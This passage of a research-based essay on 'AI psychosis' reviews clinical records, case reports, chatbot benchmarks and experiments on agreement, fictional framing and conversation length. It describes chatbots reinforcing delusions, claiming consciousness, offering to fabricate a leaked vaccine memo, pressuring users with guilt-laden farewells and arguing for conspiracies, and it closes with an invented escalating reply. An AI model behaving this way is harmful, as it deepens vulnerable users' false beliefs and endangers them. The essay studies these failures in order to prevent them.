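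The 61% is the share of the chatbot cases that were first psychotic episodes, not the share of first-episode patients whom a chatbot harmed. A first psychotic episode is also not necessarily a first psychiatric problem. Only four of the 28 patients had no history of outpatient treatment, so at least 13 of the 17 in a first episode had one. By the same arithmetic, at least five of the 17 had already stayed in a psychiatric hospital, presumably for something other than psychosis.

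Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness are especially vulnerable to harmful exchanges with chatbots. This would fit Conrad's account, in which the patient feels uneasy before a delusion forms. A chatbot could suggest an explanation for that unease.

But the records could produce some of the difference. A patient treated for years has many more notes that might mention a recipe from ChatGPT, so the neutral group would be mostly long-term patients even if chatbots were equally risky at every stage of illness. The group with AI-themed delusions does not obviously have this problem, but its median age was nine years higher, and older patients are less likely to be in a first episode.

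Two raters also judged the chatbot's role in the 28 cases. They called it an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six, and a catalyst of new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. One case fitted no category, and the raters put none under "coauthor", the category for a harmful story that develops through repeated dialogue.

These ratings appear to favor prior vulnerability, but they don't count against co-construction. A progress note might record that a patient "has been talking to ChatGPT about the government" but would probably not show who introduced which idea. Each patient also received only one label, so a chatbot that both amplified a delusion and added to it could count only as an amplifier. Records like these would not show the two-way influence that Mehta and colleagues found in chat logs.

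### Rates that measure different things

The 28 cases are 0.013% of the 215,712 patients whose records Bergson and colleagues searched, or about one in 7,700. They write that this rate "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, which appear to be the latest the company has published.

The similarity is probably a coincidence. The Vanderbilt figure covers more than three years and counts patients whose clinicians noted a harmful use of a chatbot. OpenAI's figures cover a single week and include any sign of illness, whatever its cause. OpenAI's figures also don't show that ChatGPT's users are ill unusually often. If three in every 1,000 users had a psychotic disorder, that would be more than four times the share in OpenAI's estimate, but many of these people would have no symptoms in any given week, and others would never mention their symptoms to a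 chatbot. Both rates are therefore compatible with chatbots causing many psychotic episodes or none.

### The stress-vulnerability model

The psychologists Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring proposed in 1977 that psychosis begins when stress exceeds what a person can cope with, and that some people can cope with less than others. Genes, early trauma and habits of thought can make someone more vulnerable. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, apply this model to chatbots. In their view, a chatbot available all night can disturb sleep, and one that always confirms a belief can replace the friends who would have questioned it.

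To illustrate the model, suppose people become ill when their vulnerability and stress add up to 10 or more. One person has a vulnerability of 3 and another of 7, and ordinary life puts each of them under a stress of 2. Weeks of late-night conversations with a chatbot add another 2. This brings the first person to 7, who stays well, but takes the second from 9 to 11, who becomes ill.

The second person became ill only because they had both the vulnerability and the chatbot. If most heavy users are like the first person, their good health is no evidence that the chatbot is safe for the second. But a breakup or a strong drug, which Michigan Medicine gives as typical triggers, could also have triggered the second person's illness. The chatbot may have brought forward an illness that would have started a year later for another reason.

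Hudon and Stip propose measuring hours of use, late-night use and emotional involvement, and testing whether these matter more for people with known vulnerabilities. The study would be useful, but a positive result would not prove that the exchange between user and chatbot has an effect of its own. In the example, stress and vulnerability simply add up, yet the chatbot harms only the vulnerable person, because only that person was near the limit.

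Researchers would also have to measure vulnerability before anyone becomes ill. So far there is more theory than data. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) covers seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual.

### People with no psychiatric history

Danish psychiatrists have described a student in his twenties whose case is hard to explain by prior vulnerability. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, did not use drugs, and slept about eight hours a night according to his smartwatch. He was under strain from his master's thesis, serious illness among his relatives and a foot injury. He uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. The result impressed him so much that he began using the chatbot intensively. Within weeks he believed that he belonged to a secret resistance movement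 and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT kept affirming these beliefs, even while he was in hospital.

Seven months after his discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full-time, though he had never taken the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. He is certain that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree. They may be right, but he was diagnosed with a manic episode with psychotic symptoms, and many people with bipolar disorder have their first episode at about his age. Seven months is also too short to tell whether he will have another.

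If people like him are a separate group, they should stay well for years once they stop using the chatbot, and mental illness should be no more common in their families than in anyone else's. The three Vanderbilt patients whom raters considered previously healthy are far too few to test this. It is also hard to say who belongs in the group, because almost everyone has at least one of the risk factors that Pierre and colleagues say a doctor might miss in a person with no known disorder. These include caffeine, recent stress and a willingness to suspend disbelief.

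Hospital records also leave out many of the most relevant people. Bergson and colleagues included only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Allan Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic, so Brooks would not have counted if that therapist had written the notes. The logs that Moore and colleagues collected have roughly the opposite bias, since they came from people who already blamed a chatbot or from their families. Given these biases, it is unsurprising that prior illness looks important in hospital records and the chatbot looks important in the logs.

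Even when a patient reaches a hospital, the notes may omit the chatbot's part in the illness. The Danish student told the emergency department that some of his ideas had developed while he corresponded with ChatGPT, but nobody asked him more about it. About six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article about chatbot delusions and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist then read the full log and learned how grandiose the delusions had been, which settled the diagnosis.

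### Without the chatbot

No medical record can show whether Ms. A would have become ill if she had spent that sleepless night watching television. Researchers sometimes answer such questions by studying whole populations. If chatbots caused many additional psychoses, hospitals should have seen more first episodes since 2022. But 17 first episodes in more than three years, at a medical center with records on more than 200,000 patients, would be too few to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

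A better approach might be to compare each patient's chatbot use in the weeks before an episode with their use in earlier, healthy weeks. Genes and upbringing would be the same in both periods, so they could not explain a difference. But early symptoms could explain one if people who are becoming ill start chatting more, as the 19-year-old did. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (2026) describes it as equally plausible that illness leads to heavier use, and adds that this use may then make the illness worse.

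To separate the two, researchers need to know whether the first symptoms came before or after the heavy use. Chat logs are dated, and medical records contain the history that the logs lack. Psychiatrists at UCSF and scientists at Stanford plan to compare the logs and records of the same patients, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

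## Experiments with simulated and real users

Clinical records and chat logs come from people who have already become ill or come to harm, which makes it hard to separate the chatbot's effect from the rest of their lives. In an experiment, researchers can change one feature of a chatbot and keep the others the same. Because they can't ethically try to make volunteers delusional, some test chatbots on a fixed script or on a simulated user, a language model that plays the human side of the conversation. Others have real people talk to a chatbot about something where a mistake does little harm, such as a number puzzle. Tests with simulated users measure only what the chatbot writes, so researchers need real people to measure changes in belief, and can then measure only mild ones.

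### From one message to twenty turns

The simplest test is to send a chatbot one message and grade the reply. Shen and colleagues did this in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (JAMA Psychiatry, March 2026). According to The Washington Times (2026), they wrote 79 statements that someone with psychosis might plausibly type, and compared ChatGPT's replies to them with its replies to 79 ordinary statements. For GPT-5, the odds of an inappropriate reply were about 9 times as high for the psychotic statements. The odds ratio was 14 for GPT-4o and 43 for the free version of ChatGPT. If a chatbot replied inappropriately to 5% of ordinary statements, an odds ratio of 9 would mean it did so for about 32% of psychotic ones. The estimates are imprecise, and according to JAMA Network's news release, their confidence intervals overlap.

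A single-message test can detect a chatbot that fails immediately, but it would have missed what happened to Allan Brooks because the chatbot correctly answered his first question, which was about pi.

Paech's *Spiral-Bench* (2025) tests chatbots in 20-turn conversations with a simulated user. Kimi K2, an open-source model, plays the user. It receives one of 30 opening prompts, for instance about a vaccine conspiracy, and instructions to act as a "seeker" who is curious, trusting and easily led. The program then splits the transcript into chunks and sends each one to a judge model, usually GPT-5, with a list of nine behaviors to look for. Four are protective, such as pushing back or suggesting help, and five are risky, such as reinforcing a delusion or claiming to be conscious.

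The judge records each instance it finds and rates its strength from 1 to 3. Suppose it finds six instances of delusion reinforcement in the 20 replies, four of strength 2 and two of strength 3. The strengths add up to 14, or 0.7 per turn. The program averages such figures over all the conversations, and the public leaderboard combines them into a safety score from 0 to 100, as The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* explains.

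Automated tests like this one usually reach the chatbot through its API, a connection meant for programmers, while most people use the website or app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They ran each of 14 of Paech's opening prompts with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and on the ChatGPT website, where research assistants copied every message across by hand. This produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

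GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website than through the API, but the difference was smaller. An API test would therefore have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues still found a real improvement on the website, where GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior as GPT-5.

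On the website, the two models also suggested outside help about equally often overall, but at different times. GPT-4o suggested it most often at the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the simulated user got worse. An average over single replies would not show this difference.

In August 2025, GPT-5, tested through its API, showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behavior on these prompts. In October, under the same name, it showed roughly the reverse. OpenAI had presumably changed the model in between, so a published benchmark score may describe a chatbot that no longer exists.

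*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) used fixed scripts instead of a simulated user. A doctor on the team wrote eight scenarios of 12 messages each, in which a lonely or curious user forms a delusion, becomes sure of it and finally asks for help acting on it. Each scenario has an explicit version, in which the user openly states the belief and the harmful plan, and an implicit version, in which the user hides the same plan behind innocent-sounding requests. A judge model scored the replies from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (agrees with it or adds to it).

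The eight chatbots averaged 0.91, close to the middle score for a reply that neither confirms nor denies the belief. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the chatbot never suggested any kind of help. The chatbots gave significantly worse replies in the implicit versions of the scenarios. In the implicit version of "The Unseen Connections", six of the eight got the worst possible score for confirming the delusion. These models are now out of date, but the difference between scenario versions is still informative because ARG players and people in delusional spirals both tend to proceed by hints and questions.

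A script makes the comparison between chatbots fair because they all receive the same messages, but the scripted user can't respond to what the chatbot says. Even if a chatbot's reply at turn 5 would talk a real person out of the delusion, the message at turn 6 will still come from a user who believes it more than ever.

### Agreement

Researchers have tested agreement more thoroughly on real people than any other chatbot feature. Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 volunteers to test their mathematical model with a variant of a classic puzzle. A chatbot showed each person the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. It then showed another sequence that obeyed the rule, and the person guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was only that all three numbers were even.

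Someone who guesses "numbers that increase by 2" will feel encouraged by 8-10-12, although that sequence also fits the true rule. The sequence 2-8-14 would show them that they were wrong. Batista and Griffiths assigned about 100 people to each of five versions of the chatbot. When the chatbot showed random even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule. When it chose sequences that contradicted the person's guess, 14.1% did, and when it chose sequences that confirmed the guess, 8.4% did. With GPT-5.1 given no instructions about choosing sequences, 5.9% found the rule.

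Confidence rose by 9.5 points on average with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 points with ordinary GPT-5.1. It fell by 20.6 points with the contradicting chatbot and by 56.8 with the random one. Most of the difference between the groups therefore comes from people who lost confidence when they saw numbers that disproved their guess. Agreement added only a little confidence, but it kept people with a mistaken guess from seeing such evidence.

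The fifth chatbot had instructions to praise people and make them feel intelligent, but none about which numbers to show. Of the people who talked to it, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the share with ordinary GPT-5.1, though so few people succeeded that the difference could be chance. There is no sign that praise made people worse at the puzzle, and the examples they saw seem to have mattered instead.

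It is less certain that GPT-5.1 was being sycophantic, because a program that has to continue a number game after 2-4-6 might well produce 8-10-12 regardless of the user's guess. In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. This difference could have distorted the averages, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

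Other experiments have used topics that people care about more. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had participants chat live with a chatbot about a conflict they had with another person. Those given a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one scale point more in the right than those given a non-sycophantic one, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also thought its responses were better and were more willing to use it again. Batista and Griffiths describe similar results from Rathje and colleagues, whose participants held more extreme and more certain attitudes after brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic.

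These experiments randomly assigned people to chatbots, so they are good evidence that agreement causes overconfidence. But the participants generally already held the opinion that the chatbot strengthened. Feeling more justified in a quarrel is also much less extreme than believing that one has broken the world's encryption, and nobody has shown that the same effect, repeated for weeks, would produce such a belief.

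The best evidence against the idea that talking to a chatbot generally weakens people's grip on reality comes from chatbots that argue with users. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

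In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and other colleagues tested whether a chatbot could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. They chose people who were unsure about a theory and told GPT-4o to argue either for it or against it. GPT-4o raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. So which side a chatbot argues clearly matters, and being unsure is enough to make someone persuadable. In both studies, however, the chatbot was told to persuade people about a theory that already existed, whereas Brooks and ChatGPT made theirs up as they went along.

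Tests with simulated users help to show which sort of agreement is dangerous. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) created 30 imaginary people from features of 40 reported cases and simulated each one twice, once with a delusion and once with the same level of distress but no delusion. Every conversation lasted 16 turns and ended in talk of self-harm or of harming others. All six chatbots rarely confirmed anything delusional when the simulated user had no delusion. When the user did have one, four open-weight models confirmed delusional ideas in 41% to 61% of their replies.

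The delusion also affected whether a chatbot suggested help. One small model, OLMo-3-7B, suggested it at least once during the dangerous final turns of 66% of the ordinary conversations, but only 22% of the delusional ones. The models recognized the distress in both versions, rating it at least moderate almost equally often when the researchers had them assess it before replying. Apparently, a model could recognize that a person was in trouble and still treat the trouble as part of a spiritual mission.

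Aquilina and colleagues then looked at what came before these failures. Longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were correlated with fewer suggestions of help in delusional conversations (a correlation of −0.44), but with slightly more in ordinary ones. Emotional validation, such as telling a user that their fear makes sense, was associated with fewer suggestions in both kinds of conversation. The researchers propose that each unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder to intervene later. They did not vary how often the chatbots accepted premises, so this part of the study is correlational.

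The experiment by Nicholls and colleagues suggests the same thing. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on several behaviors, rating praise separately from acceptance of the delusion. GPT-4o scored only 1.0 for praise and was the least warm of the five models, but scored 2.1 for accepting the delusion.

### Closing offers, memory and persona

Many chatbot replies end by proposing something else to do. In one of the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional memo from a whistleblower about tampering with vaccine vials. After writing it, GPT-4o suggested adding the memo to a case file for the user's mother, or producing a fake official denial as well. The simulated user only had to say yes. These offers work much like the breadcrumbs that show ARG players where to look next, except that nobody knows where the chatbot's offers will lead.

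*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) comes closest to a causal test. Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. In more than a third of them, the app replied with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The researchers then reproduced these replies in controlled chats with American adults. The replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

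That is good evidence that the end of a reply can keep people talking. But the experiments did not measure false belief, and people who keep talking because they are curious or annoyed don't necessarily believe anything new. It would be easy to design a test of whether closing offers affect belief. Two groups could use the same chatbot for a week, one with closing offers and one without, and then rate their confidence in the ideas they had discussed.

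There is even less evidence about memory. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next, and they list memory's untested effect as a limitation. *DelusionEval* also did not use memory systems. Its researchers suggest that memory and other features of the real product may partly explain why GPT-4o behaved better in their replays than in the original conversations, though the way they selected those conversations would also produce a gap.

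The effect of a human-like persona is hard to isolate because the persona usually comes with other changes. The personas in Dohnány and colleagues' simulation differed mainly in how they treated the user's suspicions, not in how human they seemed. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, in which they trained models to be warmer. According to Aquilina and colleagues' summary, the training made the models more likely to validate false beliefs.

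However, the two safer models that Nicholls and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were warmer than GPT-4o, so warmth does not seem to separate safe models from unsafe ones. The safer models often drew on the relationship established earlier in the conversation, and took responsibility for past mistakes so that the user would not feel betrayed by the change of course. This is rather like a puppet master gently stepping out of character. Warmth may make a given model more agreeable and also make a correction easier to accept, in which case the effect of a persona would depend on what the chatbot used it for.

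None of these tests measured whether real people are more likely to believe a false claim from a chatbot with a name and a personality than from one without them. Osler's account of the chatbot as a companion predicts they would be.

### Fictional framing

Chatbots write a lot of fiction, and a message about secret missions or living machines could easily be the start of a story. Nicholls and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast seemed to respond to the genre of a message instead of checking whether the user might be ill. When a user wrote in the first message of a conversation that their reflection was an evil being, Grok agreed and told them to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backward. When another message used the language of computer simulations, Grok replied in the style of science fiction and agreed that the user had been promoted to administrator.

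The researchers also tried changing some of the prompts. Grok had answered a declaration of love soberly, saying that it had no emotions or consciousness. But adding specific details to a prompt often transformed the reply. Here the researchers added plot elements, such as calling the chatbot "Anima" and mentioning discoveries it had supposedly made with the user. These trials were informal and separate from the main experiment, so they are a weak causal test. The added details also suggested a relationship as well as a story.

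*DelusionEval* contains some more direct evidence of how the confusion arises. One Qwen model, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. In a conversation about whether the AI was sentient, it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" the user's love made it alive. The user would normally see the claim to be alive but not the qualification.

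The vaccine memo shows how a fiction marker can lose its effect even when the user sees it. GPT-4o first described the memo as fictional and "just as a thought experiment". After writing it, GPT-4o said approvingly that it "looks and reads like a real internal leak". *Sanningen om Marika* had a similar problem, because it had only one disclaimer against pages of convincing material. A person who opened the conversation later, or read only the last few messages, might not realize that the leak was invented.

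No experiment described here changed only whether the content was labeled as fiction. Researchers could send a chatbot the same delusional message with and without a sentence saying it is part of a novel, and compare the replies. They could also have a chatbot tell real people a harmless invented story, repeating "this is fiction" at every turn, saying it only at the start, or not saying it at all, and then ask them which parts were true.

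### Length of conversation

Conversation length is the feature with the most direct tests on chatbots. Nicholls and colleagues had a researcher talk to an earlier version of GPT-5 as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually came to believe the world was a computer simulation. They then gave five other models the same twelve test messages after none, 50 or all 116 turns of that conversation. One message proposed stopping psychiatric medication, and another proposed cutting off Lee's family.

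GPT-4o's average risk score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.8 with no history to 1.5 after 50 turns and 2.1 after 116. With no history, it told the user it had no consciousness. With the full history, it described itself as "an emergent mind". Gemini 3 Pro also became significantly riskier. Grok was already so risky at the start that the history made no clear difference. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed significantly more safety behavior with the longer history, presumably because that history contained more evidence that something was wrong.

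In *DelusionEval*, which used real conversations, adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of romantic and other relationship-building replies by about 6 percentage points, slightly more than it raised the rate of delusional replies. The rate at which chatbots discouraged harm fell by about 4 points. With 350 added messages, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts, compared with 30.0% when no messages were added. The added messages had no clear effect on sycophancy, which is another sign that flattery and support for a delusion are at least partly separate problems.

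Both studies changed the content of the history as well as its length. Longer portions of Lee's conversation contained more simulation theory, and longer portions of a harmed user's log usually contained more of that user's beliefs. Neither study tested 116 turns about an unrelated topic, such as gardening. If the chatbot's replies also got worse after that conversation, length itself would be the problem, perhaps because the developer's instructions become a smaller part of the text that the model is processing. If they didn't, the problem would be what the conversation has already treated as true. Claude and GPT-4o reacted in opposite ways to the same 116 turns. Since both received the same amount of text, this makes the second explanation more likely.

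Neither study shows that a longer conversation makes the user more deluded, because no user was present.

### Results for newer models

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, mostly at the end of 2025. The imaginary user was stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He began with mildly odd experiences and ended with psychotic ideas, some of them about the AI. Four psychology students rated each reply on whether it treated the situation as a possible mental health problem. The researchers also recorded how often a model advised the user to talk to it less or stop.

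| Model | First day it treated the problem as clinical | Days it advised stepping away |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 | Never | 0 |

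The two versions of GPT-5.1 detected the problem but never suggested a break from the chatbot. Instead, they offered a lot of comfort and presented themselves as the user's helper. Sterna and colleagues regard this as a distinct kind of failure, because the user had made the AI part of his delusion.

A chatbot can raise the alarm too early. Sterna and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5's response on the third day as premature because the user had barely said anything strange by then. Aquilina and colleagues found the same model very safe but more dismissive of people's emotions than GPT-5.5, which was equally safe. Someone who feels dismissed can switch to a different chatbot, which none of these tests would record.

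Newer models generally do better, though not on everything. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of replies in Aquilina and colleagues' simulations. In *DelusionEval*, which tested models up to mid-2026, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm and violence in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots. But Grok 4.20 still behaved in delusional ways in about 70% of replies, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced romantic or relationship-building replies more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%). Giving models more time to reason made little difference.

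The developers have since released newer models, and these results may not apply to them. The GPT series got worse before it improved, with GPT-4o producing more delusional replies than the older GPT-4 Turbo (50.3% against 32.3%).

### What a simulated user assumes

The result of a test can depend heavily on who plays the user, as Claude Sonnet 4's results show. It was the safest of the eight models in *The Psychogenic Machine*, but in Sterna and colleagues' test it went along with the user for all 30 days. Tim Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), which used another set of simulated users, reports that the model did well with them but poorly on Spiral-Bench. Hua concludes that it is susceptible to the kind of person Kimi K2 plays in that test. The tests also score replies differently, so the simulated user may not be the only reason the results vary, but a single safety ranking of chatbots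 is clearly less informative than it seems.

Anyone who writes instructions for a simulated user has to decide how a person becomes deluded. Paech's seeker is trusting and excitable, so chatbots that match the user's excitement do badly. Sterna and colleagues based their user on a psychological model of psychosis that begins with stress and lost sleep. If real spirals more often start with a practical project, as Brooks's did, a chatbot could pass both tests and still fail with someone like him.

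In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tried to base simulated users on real people. They selected 1,166 Reddit users who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal, and matched them with similar users who had never posted about mental health. GPT-5-nano read five of each person's old posts and imitated their style for 34 turns with a chatbot. A classifier scored how closely the language resembled posts from those forums. The scores rose steadily for imitations of people who had posted there, and stayed flat or fell for the others.

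This is weaker evidence for prior vulnerability, or for vulnerability combined with a chatbot, than it first appears, because a language model that has just read five posts about paranoia is likely to write more about paranoia whoever it is talking to. Shimgekar and colleagues did not test the imitated user writing alone, so the chatbot's contribution is unclear. The score also measures resemblance to the forums, which include one about excessive daydreaming, and a person can describe feeling unreal in detail without believing anything false.

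Simulated users also lack a body and a life outside the chat. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, GPT-5 repeatedly urged the user, simulated by Kimi K2, to seek help, and the user finally agreed to call a crisis line. The simulated user then kept chatting while describing an ambulance ride and arrival at the hospital, and GPT-5 responded encouragingly throughout. A real person might have stopped chatting several turns earlier because they fell asleep, had a visitor or closed the laptop.

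Experiments with real volunteers avoid this problem but have others. Half of the participants in Batista and Griffiths' experiment finished the study in under five and a half minutes, whereas Brooks talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours. Costello and colleagues did deliberately raise people's belief in conspiracy theories, and a corrective conversation afterwards reversed the effect, so researchers can ethically induce some false beliefs if they are mild and easy to undo. Nobody can promise that a delusion could be reversed the same way. An ethics committee would also want to exclude anyone with a history of psychosis or several nights of lost sleep, so these experiments will mostly not show what happens to the people clinicians worry about most.

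## Changes to a single reply

When Berkowitz's players picked up the crowbars, the staff had to correct them quickly. A chatbot is in a similar position when it replies to someone who thinks they have just found a hidden message, but its developers can decide in advance what the reply should contain. People who run games have written a lot of advice on correcting players. Most of it concerns escape rooms, where a team solves puzzles in a real room within a time limit, and role-playing games, where a game master presents the story. The advice comes from experience, not experiments, so it offers ideas for chatbot replies but no evidence that they would work.

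### How game staff correct players

The simplest method is to tell players what to ignore. Room Escape Artist's *7 things that are never clues in escape rooms* (2016) lists electrical outlets and ceiling tiles. The writer doesn't know how scraps of paper get between the tiles, but is sure they are never clues. So a correction can dismiss a coincidence without explaining how it came about.

Many venues put the correction on the object. Room Escape Artist's *Escape Room Glossary* (2018) defines a "Do Not Touch" sticker as marking props that are "out of play". CamLARP, a live role-playing group, has players ignore anyone in a high-visibility jacket and any item with a high-visibility marking. Someone who arrives late or misses the briefing can still see these labels. *Sanningen om Marika*, by contrast, had a single pop-up for a whole website.

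Mistaken theories are harder to correct than mistakes about objects. According to The Alexandrian, a blog about role-playing games, players become attached to suspects they have invented and build complicated theories to make the evidence fit those suspects. Even what the game master considers an "incontrovertible refutation" may not persuade them. In *Red Herrings and Ticking Clocks*, Laws (2020) recommends reining players in when speculation slows the game, and suggesting that they collect more facts before trying to reconstruct events.

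Live role-players also have calls that interrupt the story. At Treasure Trap, a society in Durham, "Time Out!" suspends play. Big Bad Con's *Safety Cards* (2018) distinguish "cut", which halts the game for a discussion, from "brake", which a player uses to ask the others not to make the scene more intense.

Old clues can mislead new players. A "ghost puzzle" is what remains of a puzzle that is no longer part of the game. Room Escape Artist (2018) advises escape room owners to remove leftover props or make them work again, and to paint over old markings on the walls.

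### What these practices suggest for chatbots

| Practice in games | Change to the reply | Evidence with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Telling players that something is not a clue | Say what the evidence does not show | Tested on volunteers, but only as part of longer corrections |
| Labeling things outside the game | Separate the user's claim from the chatbot's additions | Inferred from games |
| Asking players to collect more facts | Propose a test that the idea could fail | Partly tested, with a number puzzle |
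| Calling "brake" | Leave out the closing offer | Effect on belief untested |
| Calling "time out" or "cut" | Drop the role | Inferred from games |
| Removing old clues | Withdraw an earlier false statement | Tested on volunteers |

Withdrawing false statements has the best support. In one of the conspiracy experiments described earlier, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for theories that participants were unsure about, and their belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

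This is encouraging, but the participants had held their stronger belief for only a few minutes. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the rebuttals from the effect of learning that the chatbot had lied.

A chatbot can also correct itself. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared a chatbot's own correction of an error with corrections from an expert and a webpage. Belief in the error fell by similar amounts (2.8, 3.0 and 2.6 points on average), but the chatbot kept more of its credibility when it corrected itself. The published correlations imply only about 33 people in each group, so the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point. People who had disclosed more about themselves changed their minds more when the chatbot made the correction, but not when the expert or webpage did. Self-correction might therefore help someone who has confided in a chatbot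 for weeks, though keeping the chatbot credible may not be good for that person.

When a chatbot corrects itself, the old statement stays in the transcript. Chatbots' earlier replies seem to strongly influence their later ones, so a retraction might have to be explicit and be repeated whenever the old claim comes up. No study seems to have measured how well a retraction stops a chatbot from returning to its earlier story.

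Instructing a chatbot to be accurate isn't enough to stop it from strengthening false beliefs. When Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate information, the share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the accuracy instruction. Some of this rise may have come from the remaining false claims, and some from a one-sided choice of true facts, the danger described in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. A reply should therefore also mention facts that don't fit the theory.

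No experiment has tested labels that separate the user's claim from the chatbot's additions, but a related change, phrasing the claim as a question, works well. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into statements of varying certainty and sent all the versions to three chatbots. The chatbots showed almost no sycophancy when replying to questions and much more when replying to statements, especially when the user was "convinced".

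The researchers then had a model rewrite the user's statement as a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model rewrote the statement and passed on only the question. But passing on only the question removes signs that the user is frightened or completely certain. The experiment used single messages on topics with no clear answer, so it did not measure false belief.

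The evidence on tests that an idea could fail comes from the number puzzle. Batista and Griffiths found that counterexamples lowered people's confidence but did not make them significantly more likely to find the rule than confirming examples did (p = 0.14). Random sequences helped far more. This suggests that if users can get evidence from somewhere else, a chatbot shouldn't choose it for them, even to prove them wrong.

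Chatbots may also be bad at designing tests. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines whether language models, like people, mostly test examples that fit their current guess. It cites an earlier study in which models could try up to 30 sequences before guessing a rule. The best model succeeded 26% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a developer would be wise to ask the model explicitly for a result that would count against the idea.

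Some users already remove chatbots' closing offers, although nobody has tested whether these offers affect belief. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes one user who set up a mode in which the chatbot answers without adding "if you need more help, let me know", and another who asks it, "What am I overlooking?" These habits help only people who already suspect a problem.

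### An invented exchange about a number pattern

Suppose a user has three receipts that end in 14, 28 and 42. A chatbot playing an oracle has named this sequence the "Sevenfold Key" and said that other people have found it too. The next receipt ends in 63. The user writes that the Key must be a message, and that someone is putting it where only the user will notice it.

An escalating reply might be: "You notice what others miss. The Key skipped 56, and the message is hidden in that gap. Whoever is sending it knows you're ready. Shall I search your old phone numbers for the missing term?"

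The numbers had been going up by 14, so the next should have been 56. The reply turns this break in the pattern into a new clue. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* codes this sort of move as explaining away counterevidence. The reply also adds the idea that the sender knows about the user, which the user had not suggested. The closing offer would then supply so many digits that some pattern would be bound to turn up.

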